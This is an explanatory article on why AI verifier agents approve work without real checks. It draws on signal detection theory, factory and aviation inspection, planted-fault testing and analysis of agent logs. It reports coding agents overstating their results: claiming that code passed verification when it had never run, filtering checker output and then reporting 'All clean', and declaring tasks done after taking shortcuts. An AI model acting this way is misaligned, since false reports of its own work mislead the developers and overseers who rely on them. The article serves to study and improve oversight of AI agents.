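# Why AI verifier agents approve claims without checking them, and which remedies from quality control carry over

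## What a verifier agent does and what counts as a check

A verifier agent is an AI model that accepts or rejects work done by another agent or a person. The producer of that work is usually a second AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps, issues commands, edits files and ends with a report on what it did. Developers use verifiers for much the same reason that factories inspect finished goods. Producers make mistakes without noticing them, and people don't have time to reread everything. Verifiers make mistakes too, and a wrong approval is often worse than a wrong rejection because nobody may look at the work again once it is approved.

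Verifier agents grew out of a simpler practice, in which a strong language model grades chatbots' answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied this practice and called it "LLM-as-a-judge". GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. These judges read the answers but ran nothing to check them. On ten maths questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt. It could solve at least one of those problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Prompting it to reason step by step cut the count to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. Twenty trials on a 2023 model are weak evidence of today's error rates, but they show that a judge can accept a wrong answer even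 when it could have worked out the right one.

Once producers began to work in files and terminals, verifiers could do more than read. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) distinguishes execution-based verification, which runs the code, most often through unit tests, from execution-free verification, which scores a change without running it. Running the code ties the verdict to the real repository, but it can require set-up for every case and may give a sparse or brittle signal. Reading the change takes less work but is less reliable, and the verdict sometimes depends more on style than on function.

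### One claim and the evidence for it

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. The agent edits two files and reports that all tests pass. A second agent, with access to the same repository, receives this report and must accept or reject it. "All tests pass" is a claim, meaning a statement about the work that can be true or false.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that in 61.3% of first attempts the agent ran tests, passed on the last run and stated that it had succeeded. A passing last run was not associated with fewer "silent misses", so even a true claim that the tests passed may be weak evidence that the work is correct.

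A check is an action that obtains evidence about the claim beyond the producer's own words. Running the test suite or opening a test file to see what it tests is a check, but rereading the report and finding it plausible is not. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, used a similar definition to label the logs of ten AI models at work. The agent had to obtain external evidence about a task requirement, and declaring the work complete did not qualify. In one log, an agent filled the gaps in a formal proof that addition is commutative, then ran the proof compiler, which could contradict the agent's belief about its own proof. The compiler rejected line 13, and the agent repaired the step and compiled again.

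By this definition, a test log that the producer pastes into its report is still only the producer's claim. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, instructs its review agent to trust no reported reading and to rerun everything, because reported and measured readings had disagreed more than once.

The wording of a claim also determines how much evidence it needs. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) allows a verifier to mark a criterion containing "all", "every" or "none" as met only if the evidence covers the whole set. Passing results from one test file out of forty support only a claim about that file.

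### Four ways to approve defective work

Suppose three tests in the repository fail and the second agent approves anyway. It may have reached that decision in any of four ways.

A verifier agent may approve a claim without running any check, because the report is fluent and the list of edits looks sensible. In the strict sense, rubber-stamping means approving a claim without a check that could have shown it to be false. An agent that lists the contents of a folder and then approves the claim "all tests pass" is also rubber-stamping, since a folder listing could not have shown that claim to be false.

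A verifier may run a check that is too narrow, such as only the tests next to the edited files when the failures are elsewhere. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a subtler case in Django, a web framework. The task was to make a `flush()` command on an output wrapper pass through to the stream underneath. The agent's patch left `flush()` without effect and instead flushed the stream after every write. The official test wrote some text, called `flush()`, wrote again, and then checked only whether the underlying stream had been flushed at any point. The flushes after each write satisfied this check, so the test passed even though `flush()` still did nothing. The patch also broke output objects that can write but not flush, which had worked before. A second model's correct patch produced the same passes and failures on that test, so a verifier that saw only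 those results could not have distinguished the two patches. Gao distinguished them by clearing the record of earlier flushes and then calling `flush()` by itself.

Automated checks have this problem too. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) uses "gate" for a check written as ordinary program logic, such as a compiler or a test runner, and points out that a gate passes any work whose errors it does not test for. The verifier's instructions in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore tell it to distrust its own passes and to make sure it has not relied on a proxy check that a wrong answer could also pass, or repeated the producer's mistake.

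The agent may instead have run the right check and misread the result. Test runners sometimes crash before they reach a test, and output with no failures can look like success. Or the agent may have read the result correctly and disregarded it, for example by noting three failures and deciding they were unrelated to the change. These two cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. In one of Gao's runs, an agent's edit broke a function that the test runner needed at start-up, so neither requested test suite ran, but the agent claimed a fix. It could have misread the result or disregarded it.

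To tell them apart, someone has to record what the agent thought the check returned, separately from its verdict. Gao did this in controlled tests. In one condition, the model Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32. In the other eight, it withheld judgement even though the evidence was sufficient. In another test, all 122 delivered verdicts were correct, although sixteen responses misreported the facts. Evidently, an agent can fail at reading the evidence or at drawing a conclusion from it without failing at both. Telling an agent to run the tests helps only if it would otherwise have skipped them.

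In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and sorted their failures into 14 modes in three categories. Two modes concern verification: "no or incomplete verification" made up 8.2% of the failures and "incorrect verification" 9.1%. One system produced a chess program that compiled but broke the rules of chess, and some verifiers made only superficial checks although they were instructed to check thoroughly. The taxonomy puts missing and partial checks under the same label, which is adequate for counting failures, but choosing a remedy requires knowing which of the two occurred.

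*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to newer models. Incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones more sharply than any other failure mode. For Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones; for GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Some of that gap comes from the definition, since an agent can validate an erroneous output only where there is an error. Even so, the 50% figure suggests that many runs succeed despite poor verification.

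### Hits, misses and false alarms

A verifier is right when it approves a sound claim or rejects a defective one, and wrong when it does the opposite. Psychologists who study detection call finding what one is looking for a "hit". A verifier looks for defects, so a hit means rejecting a defective claim.

| | Verifier rejects | Verifier approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is defective** | Hit | Miss |
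| **Work is sound** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate (H) is the share of defective work that the verifier rejects, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false alarm rate (FA) is the share of sound work that it rejects.

Luo and colleagues report figures for every cell. They had ten models attempt each of the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark three times, and ran the official tests on the first complete solution from each run. Almost every agent then checked its work. On average, these checks exposed 61.43% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.25% of the correct ones, giving a miss rate of about 39% and a false alarm rate of about 10%. Because the agents were checking their own work, these figures are only a proxy for those of a separate verifier.

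The stronger producers did not catch a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 was right at the first attempt in 49% of runs and caught half of its wrong solutions, while the small Qwen3.5-9B was right in 12% and caught 70%. Perhaps a strong producer's remaining errors are harder to spot.

Human inspectors err in the same direction. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the typical error rate of industrial inspection at 20% to 30%, a figure that goes back to 1975. It also reports that misses are much more frequent than false alarms.

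### Sensitivity and criterion

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of the two errors a verifier makes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time, often for no reason.

Signal detection theory, which comes from the experimental study of perception, separates skill from leaning. It assumes that each piece of work presents the verifier with some amount of evidence of a defect. Across many pieces of sound work these amounts form a bell curve. Defective work forms a second bell curve, shifted towards more evidence, and the two overlap. The verifier rejects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d' and read "d-prime", is the distance between the centres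 of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

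The rates from Luo and colleagues, rounded to H = 0.61 and FA = 0.10, give z(H) = 0.28 and z(FA) = −1.28. Sensitivity is 0.28 + 1.28, or about 1.56, and the criterion is −(0.28 − 1.28)/2, or about 0.50. A positive criterion means that the verifier requires more evidence to reject work than a neutral one would, so it leans towards approval. A neutral verifier with the same sensitivity would miss 22% of defective work instead of 39%, but would reject 22% of sound work instead of 10%. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In an extreme case, a verifier that rejects 2% of everything, defective or sound, has a sensitivity of zero and a criterion of about 2.05.

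Cacioli (2026) notes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that a model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones needs better training data or a better architecture, while one that can but reports its confidence badly needs only recalibration.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions, so a d' computed from one pair of rates is an approximation. Dong and colleagues add that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the test, so a c of 0.50 on one set of tasks and 0.30 on another does not prove that the verifier's leaning changed. The verifier may also shift its threshold when defects become rare.

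### Search and decision

Research on human inspectors further divides the work into search, which is finding the place where a defect would show, and decision, which is judging what one finds there. Colin Drury measured them separately in *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975). In one experiment, inspectors looked for known defects in sheets of flat glass. In another, they looked straight at a small dot and decided whether it was above or below the permitted standard. Drury then combined the results to predict performance in the factory.

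The model has since worked well outside factories. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger fitted it to data from 416 airport screeners judging X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. It accounted for about 80% of the variation. Detection rose with time and then levelled off. In the model, the rise reflects search, which improves with more time, and the plateau reflects errors of decision, in which the screener sees the object but misjudges it. See and colleagues consider search less likely than decision to reach high levels of success.

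The distinction between search failures and decision failures matters even more for a verifier agent than for a baggage screener. The screener sees the whole bag on the display, but the agent sees only the producer's report and the output of its own commands. If it runs no commands, it has searched only the report. The agent fails at search when it skips a check or checks too narrowly, and at decision when it misreads or disregards a result.

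The two can produce the same overall rates. A hypothetical verifier might open the right file for 65% of defective items and reject 94% of the defects it finds there. Its hit rate is 0.65 × 0.94, or 0.61 again. With false alarms at 0.10, the criterion is again 0.50, which suggests that the verifier is too lenient. But on the items where it opened the right file, the criterion is about −0.14, a slight lean towards rejection. Telling this verifier to be stricter would add false alarms and leave most of its misses in place, because it never opened the files containing those defects.

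Some recent designs build this division in. In *VeriCUA* (2026), which verifies agents that operate a computer, a model chooses each inspection based on the results of earlier ones, until it has settled the essential requirements or used up its inspection budget. Fixed rules then turn the collected evidence into a verdict of success or failure, or an abstention. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) assigns separate model roles to extracting the claims, working out what each one requires the verifier to test, running the tests and reviewing the evidence. On 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, it was more accurate than the best verifier that only assigned scores, but a comparison of whole systems cannot show how much of the gain came from separating the roles. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded a program that violated the acceptance condition stated in the task, and the verifier saved a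 counterexample that anyone could run.

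## Measuring the miss rate with planted faults

Calculating a miss rate requires knowing which work was defective. In ordinary use, people learn of a defect only when a verifier, a user or a later test finds it, so defects that everyone overlooks are never counted. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had this problem when twelve airline inspectors examined a retired Boeing 737. The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) lists 64 flaws on the aircraft, but 49 are cracks listed because at least one of the inspectors had found them. Any crack that all twelve missed is not on the list, so the true miss rate was probably higher than the list implies.

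A planted fault is a defect that a tester puts in the work to see whether the verifier finds it. The tester has a record of every planted fault, so one that nobody finds still counts as a miss.

### Building the test

The tester starts with a list of fault types, ideally based on mistakes the producer has made before. For the coding agent that fixes how a program reads dates, the list might include a fix that fails on 29 February, a requirement left undone, a test edited so that it can no longer fail, and a report that claims a full test run when the agent ran only one file. Some faults should lie outside the files the producer edited, since a verifier that checks too narrowly will catch only the faults inside them.

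The tester then plants each fault in a finished piece of sound work and leaves the rest unchanged, including the producer's confident report. The tester also needs proof that the fault is real and that a verifier could find it. For code, a private test that passes on the original and fails on the altered copy is enough. Alharbi (2026) took a similar precaution with scientific manuscripts in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*. One type of edit changed a number in the abstract or introduction, such as a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times, but left the original figure in the results, where a careful reader could find the contradiction.

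Each piece of work should contain only one planted fault. In the FAA's experiment, all twelve inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported another clearly visible crack about five inches above it. One inspector said the whole frame would need splicing anyway and moved on. A verifier that already has grounds to reject the work may also stop looking, and the test would then count the second fault as a miss even though missing it did no harm.

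The tester has to decide in advance what counts as a detection. One of the FAA's inspectors marked cracked rivets without saying how many cracks each had, so it was unclear whether the inspector had seen 17 of the cracks. A verifier may also reject the altered work for a reason unrelated to the fault. Alharbi credited a review only if it correctly identified both the location and the nature of the error. Recording the verdict and the stated reason separately is useful because the verdict shows whether the fault would have got through and the reason shows whether the verifier found it.

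The test also needs sound items, because otherwise a verifier that rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero. AI verifiers are easier to test this way than people. A model can judge the altered and original versions of the same work in separate sessions, with no memory of the other version, so any difference between its verdicts comes from either the fault or chance. People carry over what they learn. For example, six of the FAA's inspectors began with a large panel that had few cracks, and worked slowly because they were unsure what they were looking for. They tended to speed up once they had seen a large crack.

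The verifier should receive its usual instructions and no hint of the fault types. While looking for a crack where experience suggested there would be one, an FAA inspector missed a clearly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches above that spot. File names, edit times and version history can also reveal a planted fault. If the producer's log shows the correct edit but the file contains a different one, the verifier can notice the mismatch without testing the code. Most real faults leave no such trace.

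The underlying work should be new to the verifier as well. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a trial that planted ten errors in each of five medical manuscripts. The trial used articles from 2004 to 2007, which the trainee doctors were unlikely to have read. For a language model, recent work is safer. Alharbi used papers submitted in September 2025, after the training data of both models ended.

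### Miss rates of human inspectors

Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, tested professional inspectors this way in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*. Eighty-two inspectors examined 140 weapons parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, a miss rate of 15%, but also rejected 35% of the acceptable ones.

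These rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.42 and a criterion of about −0.33, a lean towards rejection. The AI agents that Luo and colleagues tested had a similar sensitivity, about 1.56, but a criterion of 0.50. The tasks differ too much to show whether people or models are better at verification. But the inspectors' miss rate was much lower, 15% against the agents' 39%, while their false alarm rate was more than three times as high, so comparing miss rates alone would be misleading.

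An overall rate can also hide a type of defect that inspectors almost never find. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a slide deck from the middle of the study, gives preliminary results for inspectors who looked for creases, tears and similar flaws in foil tabs. The inspectors had at least a year's experience and first trained until they reached 90% accuracy. Their accuracy still ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to about 90% for others. A developer who knows only the overall miss rate can't tell which types of fault the verifier will miss.

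A simulation experiment on the inspection of a complex product, with 30% of the items defective, also gave an expected miss rate of 15%. Both results are lower than the usual figure of 20% to 30%. In slides, See attributes that range to a review of research since the 1950s. See and colleagues credit it to a book edited by Drury and Fox but name no experiment behind it. They also give an error rate of one in a thousand for very simple accept-or-reject tasks.

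The meaning of the range has also shifted. See compares the experiment's hits with an "industry average of 80%", which concerns only misses. A Sandia engineer told R&D World, a trade publication, that manual inspection is often about 80% effective, which could refer to either kind of error. The citations lead back to a book rather than a measurement, so the range is a poor standard for any particular verifier.

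In the FAA's benchmark, results varied widely even though every inspector did the same job. Besides the aircraft, the inspectors examined metal panels with 117 cracks of known length. Leaving aside the inspector who marked rivets, each found between 22 and 77 of the cracks, so miss rates ran from 34% to 81%. Many of the cracks were too short for manufacturers and airlines to treat as detectable, which makes the rates look worse than they are. False alarms varied even more, from 2 to 40 across 382 places where an inspector could have raised one. One inspector found 69 cracks with 2 false alarms, and another found 73 but raised 40 false alarms.

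Video recordings allowed the FAA to assess search separately from decision. If an inspector paused to move the flashlight or their head for another view, that counted as noticing something at a rivet. By this measure, inspectors noticed only 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets. Two inspectors made no wrong decisions about what they noticed, while the one with the fewest detections reported a defect at only 44% of the cracked rivets they had noticed. More thorough search would have helped every inspector, but this one also needed to learn what a crack on these panels looked like.

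On the aircraft itself, eleven inspectors checked 98 small brackets called tie-clips, 24 of which were cracked. Each inspector found between 12 and 21 of the cracked ones. On average, they missed 30% of the cracked tie-clips and raised false alarms on about 4% of the sound ones. Inspectors who did well on the panels did not reliably do well on the tie-clips. *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, a later study by Wenner and Spencer of 42 inspectors on a Boeing 737, again found wide differences in time spent, calls made and flaws detected.

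### Planted errors in manuscripts

Peer review is closer to an AI verifier's work than crack detection is, because a reviewer reads an author's account of their own work. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three accepted papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. They found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, a miss rate of roughly 70%. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes that in studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

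Training has done little to change this. The parent trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), compared reviewers who attended a workshop or worked through a self-taught package with a control group. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

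Changing a language model's prompt is much easier than running a workshop, and Alharbi measured its effect. In an August 2026 audit, Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Two models reviewed each manuscript with an ordinary prompt and with one that told them to compare the abstract's numbers with the results and the text with the figures. The models detected 12.1% of the errors with the ordinary prompt and 22.2% with the verification prompt, so even the better prompt left a miss rate of 78%.

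The models were Pixtral Large, from November 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from January 2025. Both were at least a year and a half old when the audit appeared. They only read the manuscripts and wrote reviews, whereas current verifier agents can run commands. Their miss rates are therefore a poor guide to those of current verifiers. The effect of the prompt may carry over better, although a current model might cross-check the numbers without being told to.

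Comparing these figures with the *BMJ* reviewers' rate of about 30% doesn't show that people read more carefully, because the errors were different and Alharbi sent none of the altered manuscripts to human reviewers. The audit also reports no false alarm rate, so it can't show whether the verification prompt raised the models' sensitivity or only lowered their criterion.

The breakdown by fault type is more informative than the total. With the ordinary prompt, Pixtral caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, while Qwen caught at most 28%. Pixtral caught 20% to 36% of the contradictory numbers, and Qwen caught at most 3%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show that it rises.

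Giving the models the figures as well as the text made detection worse. Pixtral's detection rate fell from 18% to 14% and Qwen's from 11% to 6%, while both models gave higher scores. Half of the reviews written without the figures described them anyway. A reviewer that invents evidence will approve a claim about a figure whether or not the figure supports it.

The models' scores barely separated good papers from bad ones. Given only the text, both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 for every group of papers, whereas human reviewers had averaged 3.4 for clear rejections and 6.8 for clear acceptances. Alharbi then gave Qwen the reviews and had it decide on each paper as editor. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

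### How many faults to plant

A perfect result on a small test proves little. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n planted faults is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. A verifier that catches all 50 planted faults may still miss 6% of such faults.

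When there are some misses, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true rate. With p̂ for the observed miss rate and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Twenty misses in 100 faults give a range of roughly 13% to 29%.

| Planted faults | Misses | Plausible true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | up to 14% |
| 100 | 0 | up to 3% |
| 300 | 0 | up to 1% |
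| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |

These ranges apply separately to each fault type. A test with 100 faults split evenly among five types has only 20 of each, and four misses in 20 are consistent with both a good verifier and a bad one. Alharbi's test included only nine errors that a reviewer could detect from a figure alone. A reviewer that caught none of the nine might still catch up to 28% of such errors in the long run. Measuring the false alarm rate requires a similar number of sound items.

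Comparing two verifiers takes more faults than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of telling a 20% miss rate from a 10% one, a tester needs about 200 faults for each verifier. Using the same faults for both can reduce this number, because the tester can then count the faults that only one verifier caught.

Testing a verifier on the same fault many times does not replace planting more faults. Each of Alharbi's altered manuscripts received 72 reviews (two models, twelve conditions, three repeats), for a total of 10,440 verdicts on 145 errors. The repeats show how consistently a model catches a given error but add no information about errors outside the set, so Alharbi grouped the verdicts by error in the statistical analysis.

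A human benchmark also needs many inspectors, because their performance varies widely. The FAA calculated that the difference between its group and a second group of twelve would be statistically significant only if the second group reached the same detection rate on cracks about 27% shorter, or needed cracks 37% longer to reach it. A developer who will use one model with one prompt needs to test only that combination, but the result no longer applies if either changes, as Alharbi's two prompts show.

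### What planted faults leave out

Real mistakes often run through all of the work. A producer that misunderstands a requirement is likely to write code, tests and a report that all agree with the misunderstanding. A planted edit usually leaves everything around it correct, so the evidence against it is nearby. Alharbi deliberately kept such evidence in each manuscript, because otherwise a miss might only mean that nobody could have found the error. The audit therefore did not cover errors that nothing in the paper contradicted. One way to plant a more natural fault is to give the producer a slightly falsified requirement and the verifier the true one. The producer then builds the error into everything it writes.

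Experts may also miss planted faults that don't look the way they expect. The inspector who found only 22 of the 117 cracks in the FAA's panels found 12 of the 13 most obvious flaws on the real aircraft, and tied for the most flaws overall. Choosing inspectors by their results on the panels would therefore have excluded one of the best. The FAA thought the cracks in the panels probably did not look as this inspector expected.

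How hard a fault is to find may not carry over either. On the panels, the inspectors had an even chance of finding a crack 0.13 inches long. On the aircraft, the same calculation gave 4.5 inches, with a 95% range from 2 to 72 inches, because a crack's length there had very little to do with whether anyone found it. Location and surrounding clutter differed from one crack to the next. The same faulty line of code may be easy for an AI verifier to find in a small test repository and hard to find in a large one.

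Tests usually contain far more defects than ordinary work, and a verifier may reject more readily after seeing so many. Planting faults in live work can have the same effect, and some organisations do this to keep inspectors alert.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. If something in the set-up reveals the test beforehand, the verifier may search harder than it normally would, and the measured miss rate will then be too low. Noticing that a particular fault is artificial matters less, because the verifier must have found the fault first. Some of Alharbi's errors do look artificial, such as a statement by researchers that they trained and evaluated their model on the same data. Alharbi did not test whether the reviewers noticed, but they missed 88% of the errors with the ordinary prompt, so they were probably not searching unusually hard. Pixtral, which had also proposed the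 errors, caught more of them than Qwen did. It may be the better reviewer, or it may find errors easier to spot when it proposed them itself.

A tester can check whether planted faults look artificial by mixing them with real ones from earlier work and asking a person or another model to pick out the planted ones. If the guesses are no better than chance, the planted faults probably look natural, although the verifier could still recognize the test from its set-up. A more direct test is to compare the verifier's miss rates on planted and real faults of the same type. Random audits of approved work can supply the real faults.

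## Finding out whether the verifier ran a check

Planted faults show how much defective work a verifier misses, but not why. A verifier that approves without checking can have the same miss rate as one that always checks the wrong thing, although the two need different remedies. The log of a verifier's run helps tell them apart because it lists, in order, every command the verifier issued, the command's output and what the verifier wrote.

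### Reading the log

Luo and colleagues wrote detailed rules for recognising a check in an agent's log. Running tests, executing the finished program on a specific input, compiling it, querying a service and deliberately opening an output file all count. Commands that only help the agent understand the task don't count, and neither do remarks such as "looks correct".

These rules establish that a check took place, but not that it was relevant to a particular claim. Listing a folder, for example, counts as a check that a file exists. A developer who wants to know whether the verifier tested the claim "all tests pass" has to be stricter:

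| Entry in the verifier's log | Evidence that all tests pass? |
|---|---|
| Ran the full test suite after the last edit | Yes, if the output shows that the tests ran and passed |
| Ran only the tests for dates | For those tests only |
| Ran the full suite before the last edit | For the earlier version only |
| Listed the test folder | No |
| Opened the producer's report | No |
| Wrote "I verified that all tests pass" | No |

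The order of events matters because a late edit can invalidate an earlier check. In *AgentSWE* (October 2026), a study in which coding agents built other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, but had never run the version it delivered.

The output matters as much as the command. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker called Biome but filtered the output, keeping only a summary that Biome had checked 236 files. Biome can print that summary even when it finds problems. The agent reported "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error.

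A test can also finish without testing anything. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) audited the test code released with an earlier study of AI reviewers. For one set of programming problems, the code defined its assertions, which compare a program's answer with the right one, but never called them.

Running a test on the code from before the fix can show that the test is able to fail. In an example from *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a model wrote a test for a change to Django's default file permissions. The test failed on the old code, which gave a temporary file the permissions 0600 instead of 0644, and passed on the new code. A log with both results is much stronger evidence than a log with only the pass.

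Even a sound test can pass by luck. An engineer interviewed for *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of code review at a financial technology start-up, found a test that had passed in the automated build but failed in three of five local runs. A test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the program it checks. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the software that ran the verifiers' tests called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including the correct reference. This defect affected 282 of the 323 tests the study had counted as invalid. Anyone who counts checks automatically should therefore read some of the logs by hand.

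### Why "I verified this" is not evidence

A verifier's approval is a report on its own work, and agents' reports on their own work are often wrong. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents against the records of those sessions, and found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

They also classified the errors in 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check, and 3.8% misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. Invented checks may be more common than these figures suggest, because users notice a broken feature more easily than a test that never ran.

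Typically, the agent had done some real work but overstated what it showed. One agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real service, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would now start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

*AgentSWE* found six unsupported reports among agents building a new system. In four of them, the agent said that code worked or had passed verification, although that code had never run in its final form. Across building and optimisation tasks, agents claimed completion in all nine unsupported reports. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record, so a developer who can review only some reports should start with the ones that claim success.

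Other recent results suggest that leading coding agents usually run the tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a November study of four coding agents, found that Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps for which the author could read the commands. It still confirmed 13 exaggerated claims across the four agents. In September, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that most of 14 agent configurations never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut, although Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice in 12 runs.

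The label "PASS" in an audit log needs the same caution. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten fixes that agents had marked as passing, by searching the code for the named functions and the places that call them. Four of the ten failed this test. With so few claims, the true failure rate could be from about 17% to 69%.

A model can do some of this comparison between reports and logs. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them and wrongly flagged about 4% of the faithful claims. When they gave it a procedure based on the kinds of discrepancy they had found, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged about 2%. Both error rates fell, so the procedure made the model better at telling unfaithful claims from faithful ones, not just stricter. But the model can't find a defect that left no trace in the log.

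### Ten agents that checked their own work

The September 2026 study by Luo and colleagues went further and compared agents' checks with the true state of the work. To do this, the researchers needed to know whether the solution was right when the agent began checking it. A benchmark's official tests normally grade only the final result, and by then the agent may have found and fixed its mistakes.

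Three language models read each log without seeing the official grade. They marked the command after which the agent first had a complete solution it could have submitted, right or wrong. They also recorded whether the agent's first round of checks exposed an error, exposed none or gave no usable result. The researchers generally took the majority's answer. On 20 logs whose labels people had reviewed, the three models were right in 77% to 87% of cases, so the models' labels contain some errors.

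The researchers then started a fresh copy of the task environment, repeated the agent's commands up to the marked point and ran the official tests on the result. This worked for 98% of the runs they tried to replay. Averaged across the ten models, the results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.43% |
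| Solutions that were wrong when the checks indicated an error | 92.65% |
| Solutions that were right when the checks indicated no error | 51.52% |
| Exposed errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.36% |

The agents didn't need a reminder to check. The software that ran them gave no explicit instruction to test a finished solution, yet every model did so at least 98% of the time. However, an agent that only confirmed that an output file existed also counts towards the 99.53%.

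*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* counts checks per edit, whereas Luo and colleagues count them per finished solution, which is why their results on tasks from the same benchmark seem to contradict each other. In the per-edit count, agents ran a recognised checking command after only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which they edited files, before the next edit or the end of the run. An agent that edits ten times and tests once at the end scores 10% on this measure and 100% on the one used by Luo and colleagues.

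The 51.52% figure also depends on how often the agents were right to begin with. Only 31.93% of first solutions were correct, so a clean result raised the probability that a solution was right from about 32% to 52%. If a producer were right 90% of the time and its checks had the same hit and false alarm rates, a clean result would raise that probability to about 95%. The checks were informative, but far too weak to justify approval when most of the work was wrong.

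Under the annotation rules, an error counted as exposed whenever the output visibly contradicted a requirement, even if the agent failed to notice. So the 39% of errors that escaped never appeared in the output, apart from labelling mistakes and the few checks that gave no usable result. The agents' searches failed to turn up these errors, so the criterion of 0.50 calculated earlier doesn't show that the agents judged what they saw leniently.

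The agents needed checks that could detect their errors. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* gives two examples of checks that could not. Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked prohibited word substitutions. DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that a database query returned the right output but missed the speed requirement. Both agents had received reminders to check their work.

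### Counting checks by separate verifiers

These results may not hold for a separate verifier, which can start again from the task and need not share the producer's misunderstandings. But it also has to understand unfamiliar work, and it can easily use the producer's report as a reason to skip the checks.

Few published studies count the checks in separate verifiers' logs. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* comes close. It gave a separate critic access to the producer's working environment, but it counted checking commands only for the producers. After the producer revised its work in response to the critic, average accuracy on the command-line tasks was 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points higher than without a critic. In one case, MiniMax-M2.5 had tested a search pattern for dates in a log file and declared it finished. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the IP address,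 and the pattern missed it.

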